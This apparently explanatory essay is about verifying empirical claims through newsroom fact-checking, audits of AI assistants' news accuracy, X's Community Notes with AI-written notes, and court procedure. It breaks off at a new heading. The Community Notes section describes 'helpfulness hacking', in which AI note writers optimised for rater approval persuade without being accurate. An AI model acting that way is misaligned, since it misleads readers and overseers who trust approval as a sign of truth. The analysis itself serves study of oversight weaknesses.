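Most of what people ask AI models is closer to "previously unsolved" than to a theorem. For example, the water-filtration report claims that a membrane coating loses most of its effect within a year of field use. To put this into Lean, someone would have to define "most of its effect" and "field use" and then enter the measurements as assumptions. The kernel could confirm that the conclusion follows from the measurements, but not that anyone had taken them properly or that the filters in the study resembled the ones an engineer is about to buy. Unlike a proved theorem, which stays true, a finding about a coating may hold in one river and not in another.

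Computers can still check parts of an empirical paper. The reproducibility tests in SCORE are the nearest equivalent to running a kernel, since they check only whether the stated analysis of the stated data gives the stated result. Automating them would be useful because many papers fail them. The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues suggests how much AI can currently check. On the astrophysics papers, an AI agent that could write and run its own code caught 91% of the planted errors in numbers, but 27% of the errors in how the papers described other people's work, because finding those required looking up the cited papers, which it never did.

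The hard part of verifying an empirical claim is usually checking its assumptions. Lean would accept a valid proof that a drug works even if the proof wrongly assumed that the trial assigned its patients fairly. Schroter's team broke that assumption in all three of their papers, and fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed.

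## Journalism and professional fact-checking

Journalists can look for evidence that nobody has submitted, and they don't need anyone's permission to start. Peer reviewers judge what researchers send them, so they have nothing to review when a company publishes nothing. Courts can force people to hand over documents, but only after somebody has brought a case.

In June 2014, *Fortune* magazine ran a cover story on Theranos, a company that said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The reporter, Roger Parloff, interviewed board members and the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. But Theranos kept its technology secret, and the board members' confidence probably came mostly from Holmes. Sixteen months later, John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Carreyrou had followed up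 a tip from a sceptical pathologist and found former employees who knew what happened in the laboratory. Parloff then published an account of how Theranos had misled him.

News organisations have a fairly standard procedure for avoiding such mistakes. A reporter or editor picks a subject to investigate, and the reporter looks for sources who do not depend on each other. An editor asks how the reporter knows that each claim in the draft is true. The outlet publishes the story under the reporter's name, so both lose reputation if it is wrong. Anyone who spots an error can complain, and the outlet may then print a correction.

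Parloff's sources at *Fortune* were not independent enough. He was in much the same position as a rater facing a superhuman claim, because Holmes knew far more about the technology and he could judge little beyond how convincing the account sounded. Carreyrou found people who already knew the answer, so he did not need to be a better judge of blood tests. This works only if such people exist, and when only an AI model has worked out the answer, there is no former employee who can leak it.

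People inside AI companies know how the models are trained and tested, and what the company lets them say. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to generate false medical information, among other things. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A story like this can reveal a shared cause of many false answers, which someone checking them one by one might never discover, though it does not settle whether any particular answer is true.

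### How often newspapers are wrong, and how often they admit it

The best-known measurements of newspaper accuracy come from Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon. Maier and Philip Meyer sent published stories to people who appeared in them and asked them to list the errors. They often know the facts of the story better than anyone else, although some will object to accurate reporting they dislike. Stray, a blog on journalism and technology, reproduces the results from Maier's 2005 paper. Of 3,287 stories, 61% contained at least one error, with an average of 1.36 errors per story. Seven earlier surveys, going back to 1936, had found errors in 41% to 60% of stories. The 61% includes complaints about emphasis and missing context, while 48% of stories contained at least one factual error.

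Maier then checked how many of these errors the newspapers had corrected. Sources had identified 1,220 stories as factually wrong, and the newspapers published corrections for 23 of them, or 1.9%, as Maier recounts in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. None of the ten daily newspapers in the study corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

Part of the explanation is that only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about an error. Some of the others thought the error was trivial, and some thought complaining was futile. The latter may have been right, since 130 sources asked for a correction and only four got one. The other 19 of the 23 corrections presumably began with another reader or with the newspaper itself. A 1986 study, which Brookings summarises, found that most newspapers were correcting their errors when they found them. The two results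 are compatible if newspapers find few of their errors.

Maier's figures are about twenty years old and cover local stories in print. The most recent comparable survey appears to be from 2012. It used the same method in Switzerland and Italy and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and, as Poynter (2012) reports, 51.9% of Italian ones. Most Swiss and American sources blamed the errors on journalists not understanding the subject. This is also the main reason to doubt that reporters could by themselves check an AI model's claims about subjects such as membrane coatings.

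A newspaper's published corrections are therefore a poor guide to its errors, and Maier's survey method might be more useful to an AI developer. If an AI report cites forty papers, the researchers who wrote them could each check one or two sentences quickly.

### What fact-checkers check, and whether they agree

Professional fact-checkers do a narrower job than reporters. They research a statement that somebody has already made and publish a verdict with their reasons. At PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, reporters and editors agree on one of six ratings, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia consulted relevant experts, and the whole team decided the verdict. This takes time, so fact-checkers cannot check most claims.

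How many claims fact-checkers leave unchecked depends on what counts as a claim. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) tested 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 on Google's search engine for fact-checks and got results for 15.8% of them. Rewording a claim could change the results, so the search probably missed some existing fact-checks. But these claims had circulated widely enough for researchers to collect them, unlike the sentences in an ordinary chatbot conversation, for which coverage must be close to zero.

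The small overlap between organisations also suggests low coverage. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The online encyclopedia article *Fact checking* gives the counts as 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact, 325 by the *Post* and 77 statements in common. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from this kind of overlap, by catching and marking some fish and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the two organisations had chosen independently from one pool of claims, its size would be about

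1,178 × 325 / 77 ≈ 4,970,

and together they would have checked 29% of it. Both organisations prefer prominent speakers, which makes an overlap more likely and suggests that the real pool was larger. When the speaker is famous enough, the overlap is large. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found that the *Post* had also checked 77.4% of the statements by President Trump that PolitiFact had checked.

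On the 77 shared statements, the two organisations gave the same rating 49 times and a close one 22 times. An early draft of Lim's paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes, reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0.52 means that they agreed about half as much beyond chance as they possibly could have. Lim considered this too low for social science. Most of the trouble was in the middle of the scale, where one organisation's "half true" may be another's "mostly false".

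A later comparison of PolitiFact with Snopes, another American fact-checker, covered 749 matching claims and found identical ratings for 69.6% of them. Nearly all the differences came from the rating scales, the timing or small differences between the claims, and only one pair of verdicts really conflicted. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) examined Twitter posts that users had answered with several links to professional fact-checks. On average, 97.9% of the linked verdicts agreed with the majority verdict for the post, though some of the links may have led to the same article.

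Professional fact-checkers rarely contradict each other about whether a statement is basically true or false, but they disagree fairly often about degrees. They agree more than the experts and reviewers in earlier sections did, but they also choose easier questions. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, picks claims that it has the in-house expertise to check and that can be compared with reference sources. Most superhuman claims would not meet these criteria. Two fact-checkers can also agree because they consulted the same official statistics, so an error in the statistics would make both verdicts wrong.

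### Journalists as checkers of AI

Fact-checkers and broadcasters have also begun to test AI models directly. The largest such audit by journalists is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of four AI assistants 30 common questions about the news, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

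271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. A problem counted as significant if it materially affected the answer, for example if an error could mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
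|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% figure, which attracted most of the attention, counts answers with broken or irrelevant citations even if the answers were right, so it is not the share that were false. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between assistants, and 14% lacked important context. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in them. Across the 30 common questions and some local ones, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 times.

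The BBC had done a similar audit six months earlier, which allows a rough comparison. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237, so a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

The audit has two weaknesses as an outside check. It included no answers written by people, so nobody knows how often the journalists would have found significant problems in their colleagues' work. Maier's 61% suggests that such problems would not be rare, though he counted smaller errors. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU used the report to call for more control over how AI companies use news content. Blind assessment guards against favouring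 one assistant, but not against judging all four too harshly.

The assistants in the audit are now old. The EBU said it was looking for a way to continue the audit on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have repeated it. In July 2026, it was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asking six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, mostly within a day of publication. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. The best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when they had to answer in their own words. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between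 19% and 70%. The researchers used the BBC's articles as the answer key, so if an article was wrong, a correct answer would have been marked as an error.

The company Forum AI reported worse results from a broader test. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained at least one factual error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a benchmark that uses the company's own technology to estimate how a panel of experts would judge an answer, so its results depend on how well the technology predicts the experts' judgments.

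Full Fact (2026) tested whether publishing a fact-check changes what chatbots say. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. All the models that had described a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly said he was not the mayor of New York.

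Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors it found do not give an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retried them. OpenAI also objected to the channel, and to prompts that linked to posts instead of including the images. Even so, the before-and-after comparison suggests that a published verdict can reach a chatbot's users within days without retraining, because the chatbot searches the web, where it will also find published mistakes.

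### How errors get into the news

When several news outlets report the same claim, they are often repeating a single source. Just before midnight on 3 January 2006, word spread that rescuers had found 12 trapped coal miners alive in Sago, West Virginia. People at the command centre had misunderstood a message from the rescue team, and 11 of the 12 were dead. Officials told the families about three hours later, when many morning newspapers had already gone to print with the false report. A reader who compared five of those newspapers would have found the same error in all five, because it came from the same misunderstood message.

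AI models can repeat errors in news coverage too. During the EBU audit, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called them a very stupid thing to do, and several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. A Radio-Canada journalist noticed the misquotation about three months after Trudeau spoke, and thought the coverage had probably caused ChatGPT's error.

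Other errors last for years because few editors find them newsworthy. In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing accounting software called Horizon, which wrongly showed money missing from local branches. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran those branches. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the first investigation in May 2009, after some of the accused contacted it. Other journalists followed, but Horizon dominated the national news only in January 2024, after a television drama about it. A faulty AI model whose errors each harm a few little-known people could escape attention for just as long.

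Newsrooms can also publish an AI model's fabrications as their own reporting. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelancer working for an outside supplier had produced the list with AI and had not checked it. Readers exposed the fake titles two days after the list appeared in the Sunday edition. Anyone could have caught the error by searching for the titles, but nobody did so before publication.

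Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such mistakes in *AI in journalism*, with examples from the *Mississippi Free Press* to the *New York Times*. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Since August 2026, EU law has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, according to Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). If a chatbot cites an article that another chatbot wrote, the article is hardly an independent check on the first chatbot's answer.

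### The charge of partisanship

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased.

Some evidence shows uneven treatment. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) scored how favourably six American and Indian organisations portrayed politicians. The three American organisations were all highly critical of Donald Trump, with scores of −0.61 for Snopes and −0.48 for both PolitiFact and Check Your Fact. But Check Your Fact belongs to the *Daily Caller*, a conservative outlet, so its score is hard to attribute to left-wing staff.

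*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked over 15 years. The false statements were nearly twice as likely as the true ones to mention Democrats, and about a quarter less likely to mention Republicans. Many of the false statements were attacks on Democrats, and false statements favoured Republicans more often than true ones did, so the difference in mentions does not necessarily show a bias against Democrats.

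Neither study can show whether fact-checkers look harder for falsehoods on one side or whether that side produces more of them. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that conservative Twitter users had shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. So at least part of the imbalance is probably real. The high agreement between fact-checkers makes it unlikely that individual organisations often bend their verdicts, but they could all share a bias.

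Bias in choosing what to check is much harder to rule out, because nobody has a complete list of what politicians say. An AI developer, however, has a record of its model's answers. An outside checker with access to that record could select answers at random, so that neither side's preferences would affect which ones it examined.

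## Crowd ratings of AI-written notes on X

X, formerly Twitter, built a system of user-written notes called Community Notes, which Meta adopted when it replaced its American fact-checkers. AI models now write many of the notes on X, and a crowd of volunteers decides which ones everybody sees. The programme is probably the largest working example of people outside an AI company judging factual claims by AI models.

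Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteer contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), a contributor needs an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record, but no expertise. An algorithm then classes each note as helpful, not helpful or needing more ratings. X shows only the helpful notes to all users. Most notes need more ratings and stay hidden.

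### How bridging works

If X counted votes, the political side with more raters would decide which notes appeared. Instead it uses bridging, which means approving a text only when people who usually disagree with each other both rate it well. The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and models each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

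Here μ is a constant, i_u is the leniency of rater u, and i_n is the quality of note n. The last term multiplies the rater's position on an axis of disagreement, f_u, by the note's position on the same axis, f_n. The algorithm finds the axis that best explains who disagrees with whom, without data on raters' politics. On X, this axis closely matches political ideology. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product is positive and the model already predicts a high rating, so a high rating from that person adds little to the note's quality score.

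Under the current requirements, as given in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the quality term i_n must be at least 0.40 and f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A note must also meet further conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after it is written.

Suppose that μ is 0.2, that all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and that 80 raters sit at +1 on the axis and 20 at −1. Everyone at +1 finds the first note helpful and everyone at −1 finds it unhelpful. The model then needs

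0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0,

which gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. The note fails both requirements, although 80% of raters loved it. A second note gets an average rating of 0.7 from each side. Now i_n is 0.5 and f_n is 0, so the note passes with a lower average rating than the first. The larger side gained nothing from its numbers.

The real calculation also pulls every quality score towards zero, as if about nine extra people had rated the note and found nothing in it. If a note has k ratings that exceed the model's other terms by r on average, its score is

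i_n = r · k / (k + 8.97).

The second note has r = 0.5 and needs at least 36 ratings, so it passes with 100 but would fail with 20. This requirement protects against flukes and small groups of friends, but it also holds back notes that people like. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met all the main requirements except the quality score. About a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

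### Rules for AI writers

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer through a public interface. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the interface's rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. SpaceXAI also customises its own Grok models to write notes. AI writers can only propose notes, and the rating form labels these as AI-generated. X limits each note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source.

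A new AI writer has to pass three automatic tests on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. The third test uses a model called ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. None of these tests establishes whether a note is true. A link passes if the page loads, even if the page contradicts the note. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, only five failed the ClaimOpinion test, and the rest dropped out.

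The number of notes an AI writer may then submit depends mainly on its hit rate:

(helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided).

An AI writer with 25 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 70 undecided has a hit rate of 20% (25 minus 5, out of 100), which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit drops to two a day. Human writers have no such quota. Of their notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit about five notes a day.

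An AI writer with a good record also gets access to longer lists of posts. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day on which several users have requested a note. The longest has more than 24,000 and includes posts with weaker signs of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether something is true.

These rules give AI writers a stronger incentive to avoid wasting raters' time than to be accurate, because the hit rate depends only on raters' approval.

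### One writer, half the notes

*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reported that eight AI bots were contributing about 10% of notes in November 2025. By June 2026, a single AI writer, the Community Writer, was proposing 41% of them. SpaceXAI runs it using two Grok models, one trained on what raters had liked before. It uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as everyone else's AI writers. Miller and colleagues found that from 2 to 29 June, it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed and accounted for 55% of views of shown notes, but received only 22% of all ratings. Across all writers, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier.

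AI and human writers often write notes on different posts. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues think that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and did not write another, but it may be that nobody would have written one anyway. Either way, raters of the AI-only posts had no human-written note for comparison.

The Community Writer needs fewer volunteer ratings partly because a second model checks incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three if it predicts with high confidence that the note will not succeed. Many unpopular notes are therefore deleted before they can receive the status "not helpful", so the writer's low rate of formal rejections is weak evidence that raters seldom object to its notes. The hit rate counts a deleted note as a submission but subtracts nothing for it.

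Researchers outside the company have also found that AI notes do well with raters. The R Street Institute, a think tank, analyzed 423,915 notes by humans and 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026 (*New R Street Study*, 2026). It found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each successful note, while human writers needed 908.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. X showed 13% of its 1,614 notes, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. People who rated both an AI note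 and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

All of these results measure approval. Neither Miller's team nor Li and Bakker checked how many of the AI notes were true.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The most-cited evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study in *JAMA* by Matthew Allen and colleagues. Miller and colleagues report that it found 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. (Laprevotte gives the figure as 98% and adds that medical professionals judged the notes.) This is an impressive result for volunteers, but vaccines are a favourable subject because health agencies and researchers have published so much that a writer can link to. Li and Bakker's AI writer also did especially well on health, but it had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated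 content, which it had no special tools to detect. The *JAMA* study came out more than a year before X admitted AI writers, so the 97% applies only to notes written by people.

It also leaves out the misleading posts that never got a note. *Fact-check?* (2026), which covers 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check, allows a rough estimate of how many there are. Contributors wrote critical notes on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false, and X displayed one on 27.5% of those, or 7.0% of all the posts judged false. For posts that Grok judged true, the figures were 10.0%, 15.5% and 1.6%. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, Community Notes would have a catch rate of 7.0% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. The false-alarm rate would be lower without the notes that only added context, which made up more than a third of those displayed on posts judged true.

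On these numbers, a note is fairly good evidence that something is wrong with a post, since notes are about 4.5 times as common on the posts judged false. The lack of a note is almost no evidence that a post is true, because it multiplies the odds of truth by only 0.984 / 0.930, or 1.06. Grok makes mistakes, and it may also have written some of the notes, in which case part of the agreement between notes and verdicts comes from Grok having produced both.

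Coverage seems to be worst on the topics people disagree about most. Poynter (2024) looked at heavily rated posts about the American election on Election Day 2024 and found that only 24 of their 849 notes had earned helpful status. ISD, which researches disinformation, describes a similar trade-off, in which the programme covers a very wide range of content but struggles to reach consensus on polarising topics.

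Many notes also arrive late. Laprevotte cites research that found an average delay of 26 hours after the post, and other research that found about 80% of a post's engagement happens before the note appears. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted them. But if only a fifth of the engagement is still to come when a note appears, cutting that fifth by 46% reduces the total by about 9%. This may be why a study of the programme's gradual introduction, which Laprevotte also cites, found only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation. AI writers could reduce the delay. On posts where both the Community Writer and somebody else wrote a note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

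A fast draft can do harm even if raters never approve it, though. In October 2025, an AI-written note falsely claimed that an MSNBC clip of large protest crowds in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the note and later deleted the post, and that people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation.

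### What raters can judge

X asks raters whether a note is helpful, and they judge it from a short text, a link and what they already know. For many notes, this is also enough to judge whether the note is true. If a note claims that a video is old, raters can check in seconds by opening a link to the earlier upload. A superhuman claim is harder to check because the link may lead to a long technical paper, and a rater who opens it is no better off than the engineer with the report on water filtration.

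Bridging was not designed for claims that raters cannot verify. If raters' mistakes come from their politics, the two sides make different mistakes, and the formula can separate these from the note's quality. A mistake that both sides make looks like agreement. If a note misstates how quickly a membrane coating wears out, but people of all political views find it clear and well sourced, it will have a high quality term and a position close to zero on the axis, just as an accurate note would. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that note quality has no ground truth, so researchers can judge the algorithm only by its consistency and performance.

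X lets raters give reasons for their ratings, so Li and Bakker's data include some evidence about what raters respond to. Raters who liked a note praised its sources more often when it was AI-written (58% against 51% for human notes). Raters with criticisms called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15% against 22%), but marked them as incorrect about as often (24% against 23%, a difference that could easily be chance). They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the model had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The AI notes were therefore better mostly in tone and sourcing, which a rater can see without checking the claim. The better sourcing was partly real, since the AI notes linked to more reliable outlets on average, but an article from a reliable outlet may still not support the sentence that cites it.

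Some of the programme's own staff expected this difficulty. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while people rated them. They warned that models optimised for high scores might learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate, which they called "helpfulness hacking". As one remedy, they suggested having AI models debate a note's merits for the rater. A planted-error test would measure the danger directly, but nobody seems to have published one for AI-written notes, and X could hardly put false notes on real posts to run it.

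The crowd also depends on journalists more than its reputation suggests. According to Miller and colleagues, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% for human writers, and Reuters in 7.7%, compared with 1.6%. A note that relies on a Snopes article does not independently confirm that article. New claims have no such article to cite, which would be a serious problem for proposals to attach community notes to everything, including AI answers.

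Community Notes has one advantage over the usual way of rating AI outputs. Contributors can skip notes they don't understand, and X shows a note only if it gets enough approval. If contributors are honest about what they can't judge, notes that are hard to judge will mostly stay hidden. That would hide both true and false claims, so a status of "needs more ratings" should not count as evidence against a note.

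### Coordinated rating

A note's status depends on who rates it, so people can organise to change it. Columbia Journalism Review describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, made an unsupported claim on X about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim earned helpful status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. The journal's researchers found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another one made such requests. The timing is consistent with the campaign having caused the change, but they can't show that it did.

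Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% of raters can suppress helpful notes. Promoting a bad note should be harder, because it needs support from both political sides. Laprevotte estimates that under X's current system one established account can suppress 24.4% of the notes it targets, whereas five accounts together can promote only 4.0% of theirs. But attackers can pretend to come from both sides. The algorithm also treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to place them, and Goyal and colleagues point out that approval from neutral raters affects the quality score most.

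X's formula gives every rater equal influence after adjusting for leniency and politics. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings fit the estimated quality of notes. In their tests on 45 million ratings, this method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the current method's accuracy on widely viewed notes, and it reduced the effect of simulated attacks. But the estimated quality comes from the ratings themselves, so a specialist who keeps noticing errors that everyone else misses would look like a poor rater and lose influence. X's current rules already reward agreement slightly, since a contributor's rating score rises when their ratings match a note's final status.

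### The supply of volunteers

AI writers can produce as many notes as X allows, but the number of ratings depends on unpaid people. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to earn helpful status, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten. The shortage may get worse if contributors become discouraged. According to Laprevotte, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that people whose first note reached helpful status were far more likely to write again, and most notes never reach it. Li and colleagues also worried that human writers would lose interest if AI models wrote most of the notes.

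Asking volunteers to do more than rate notes has had poor results so far. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI model drafts and then revises in response to contributors' written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Collaborative notes also covered different posts, most of which had no other note, so some of the gap may reflect harder or less visible posts.

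Participants were unusually active and had more extreme positions on the political axis than other raters. De and colleagues link this to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which found that a small group of very active raters can make the scores unstable. Of the participants' suggestions, 49% contained neither a link nor a checkable claim, and about 5% objected to any use of AI.

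## Courts

Judges have to decide the disputes properly brought to them, even when the evidence is poor, whereas volunteers on X can ignore a note they can't judge. But judges can also order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which peer reviewers, journalists and crowd raters cannot do.

### How a court tests a claim

A civil case begins when someone who claims to have suffered a loss files a complaint, which lists factual allegations and the legal claim based on them. In American courts, the other side can immediately ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if there is no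 real dispute about the facts that matter and the law favours that side. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where each side presents its witnesses and cross-examines the other's, and a judge or jury decides. The loser can appeal. Criminal cases are broadly similar, except that the state brings the charge.

Many cases end before trial, and the judge may then never decide whether the central allegation is true.

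The procedure relies on self-interest, since each side wants to find the errors in the other's account and often knows the facts far better than the judge does. AI debate uses the same arrangement, but without the power to demand documents. The procedure works badly when one side can't afford lawyers or experts, or gives up without contesting the case. Appeal is also a weaker second check than it may seem. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that American appeals are generally limited to procedural errors and rarely lead to exonerations.

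### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines which side has to prove its case and how strongly. In most civil cases, claimants must show that their claim is more likely true than not. In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on this, but one can derive a number from how bad each mistake is. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and let p be the probability of guilt. The expected harm is k(1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so convicting does less harm when

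p > k / (k + 1).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which suggests a k of 10 and a threshold of 91%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, the evidence makes guilt 97% likely for 400, 85% likely for 300, 60% likely for 200 and 20% likely for 100. On average, 783 are guilty and 217 innocent. The table shows what happens under each threshold if the court estimates the probabilities correctly.

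| Threshold | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Guilty share of acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 137 | 20 | 20% |
| 91% | 400 | 12 | 395 | 66% |

If the accusation is the claim being tested, moving to the higher threshold raises the catch rate from 37% to 94%. It also raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 50%, meaning the court rejects half of the true accusations. Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, because moving the threshold reduces one while increasing the other.

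An acquittal is therefore not a finding of innocence. At the higher threshold, two thirds of the acquitted defendants in this example are guilty. In 1995, a criminal jury acquitted the former American football player O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him responsible for the same deaths. The verdicts are consistent because the civil jury only had to find the claim more likely true than not. It also heard evidence that the criminal jury had not, including testimony from Simpson.

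The burden of proof matters most when nobody can establish the truth, as when an AI makes a claim that humans are unable to check. In an American libel case about a matter of public concern, the claimant generally has to prove that the statement is false. In England, the defendant has to prove that it is true, and German law is similar for damaging factual claims. If an AI model made a damaging claim about such a matter and nobody could confirm or refute it, the developer would tend to win in the United States and lose in England, but neither result would be evidence of whether the claim was true.

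### How often convictions are wrong

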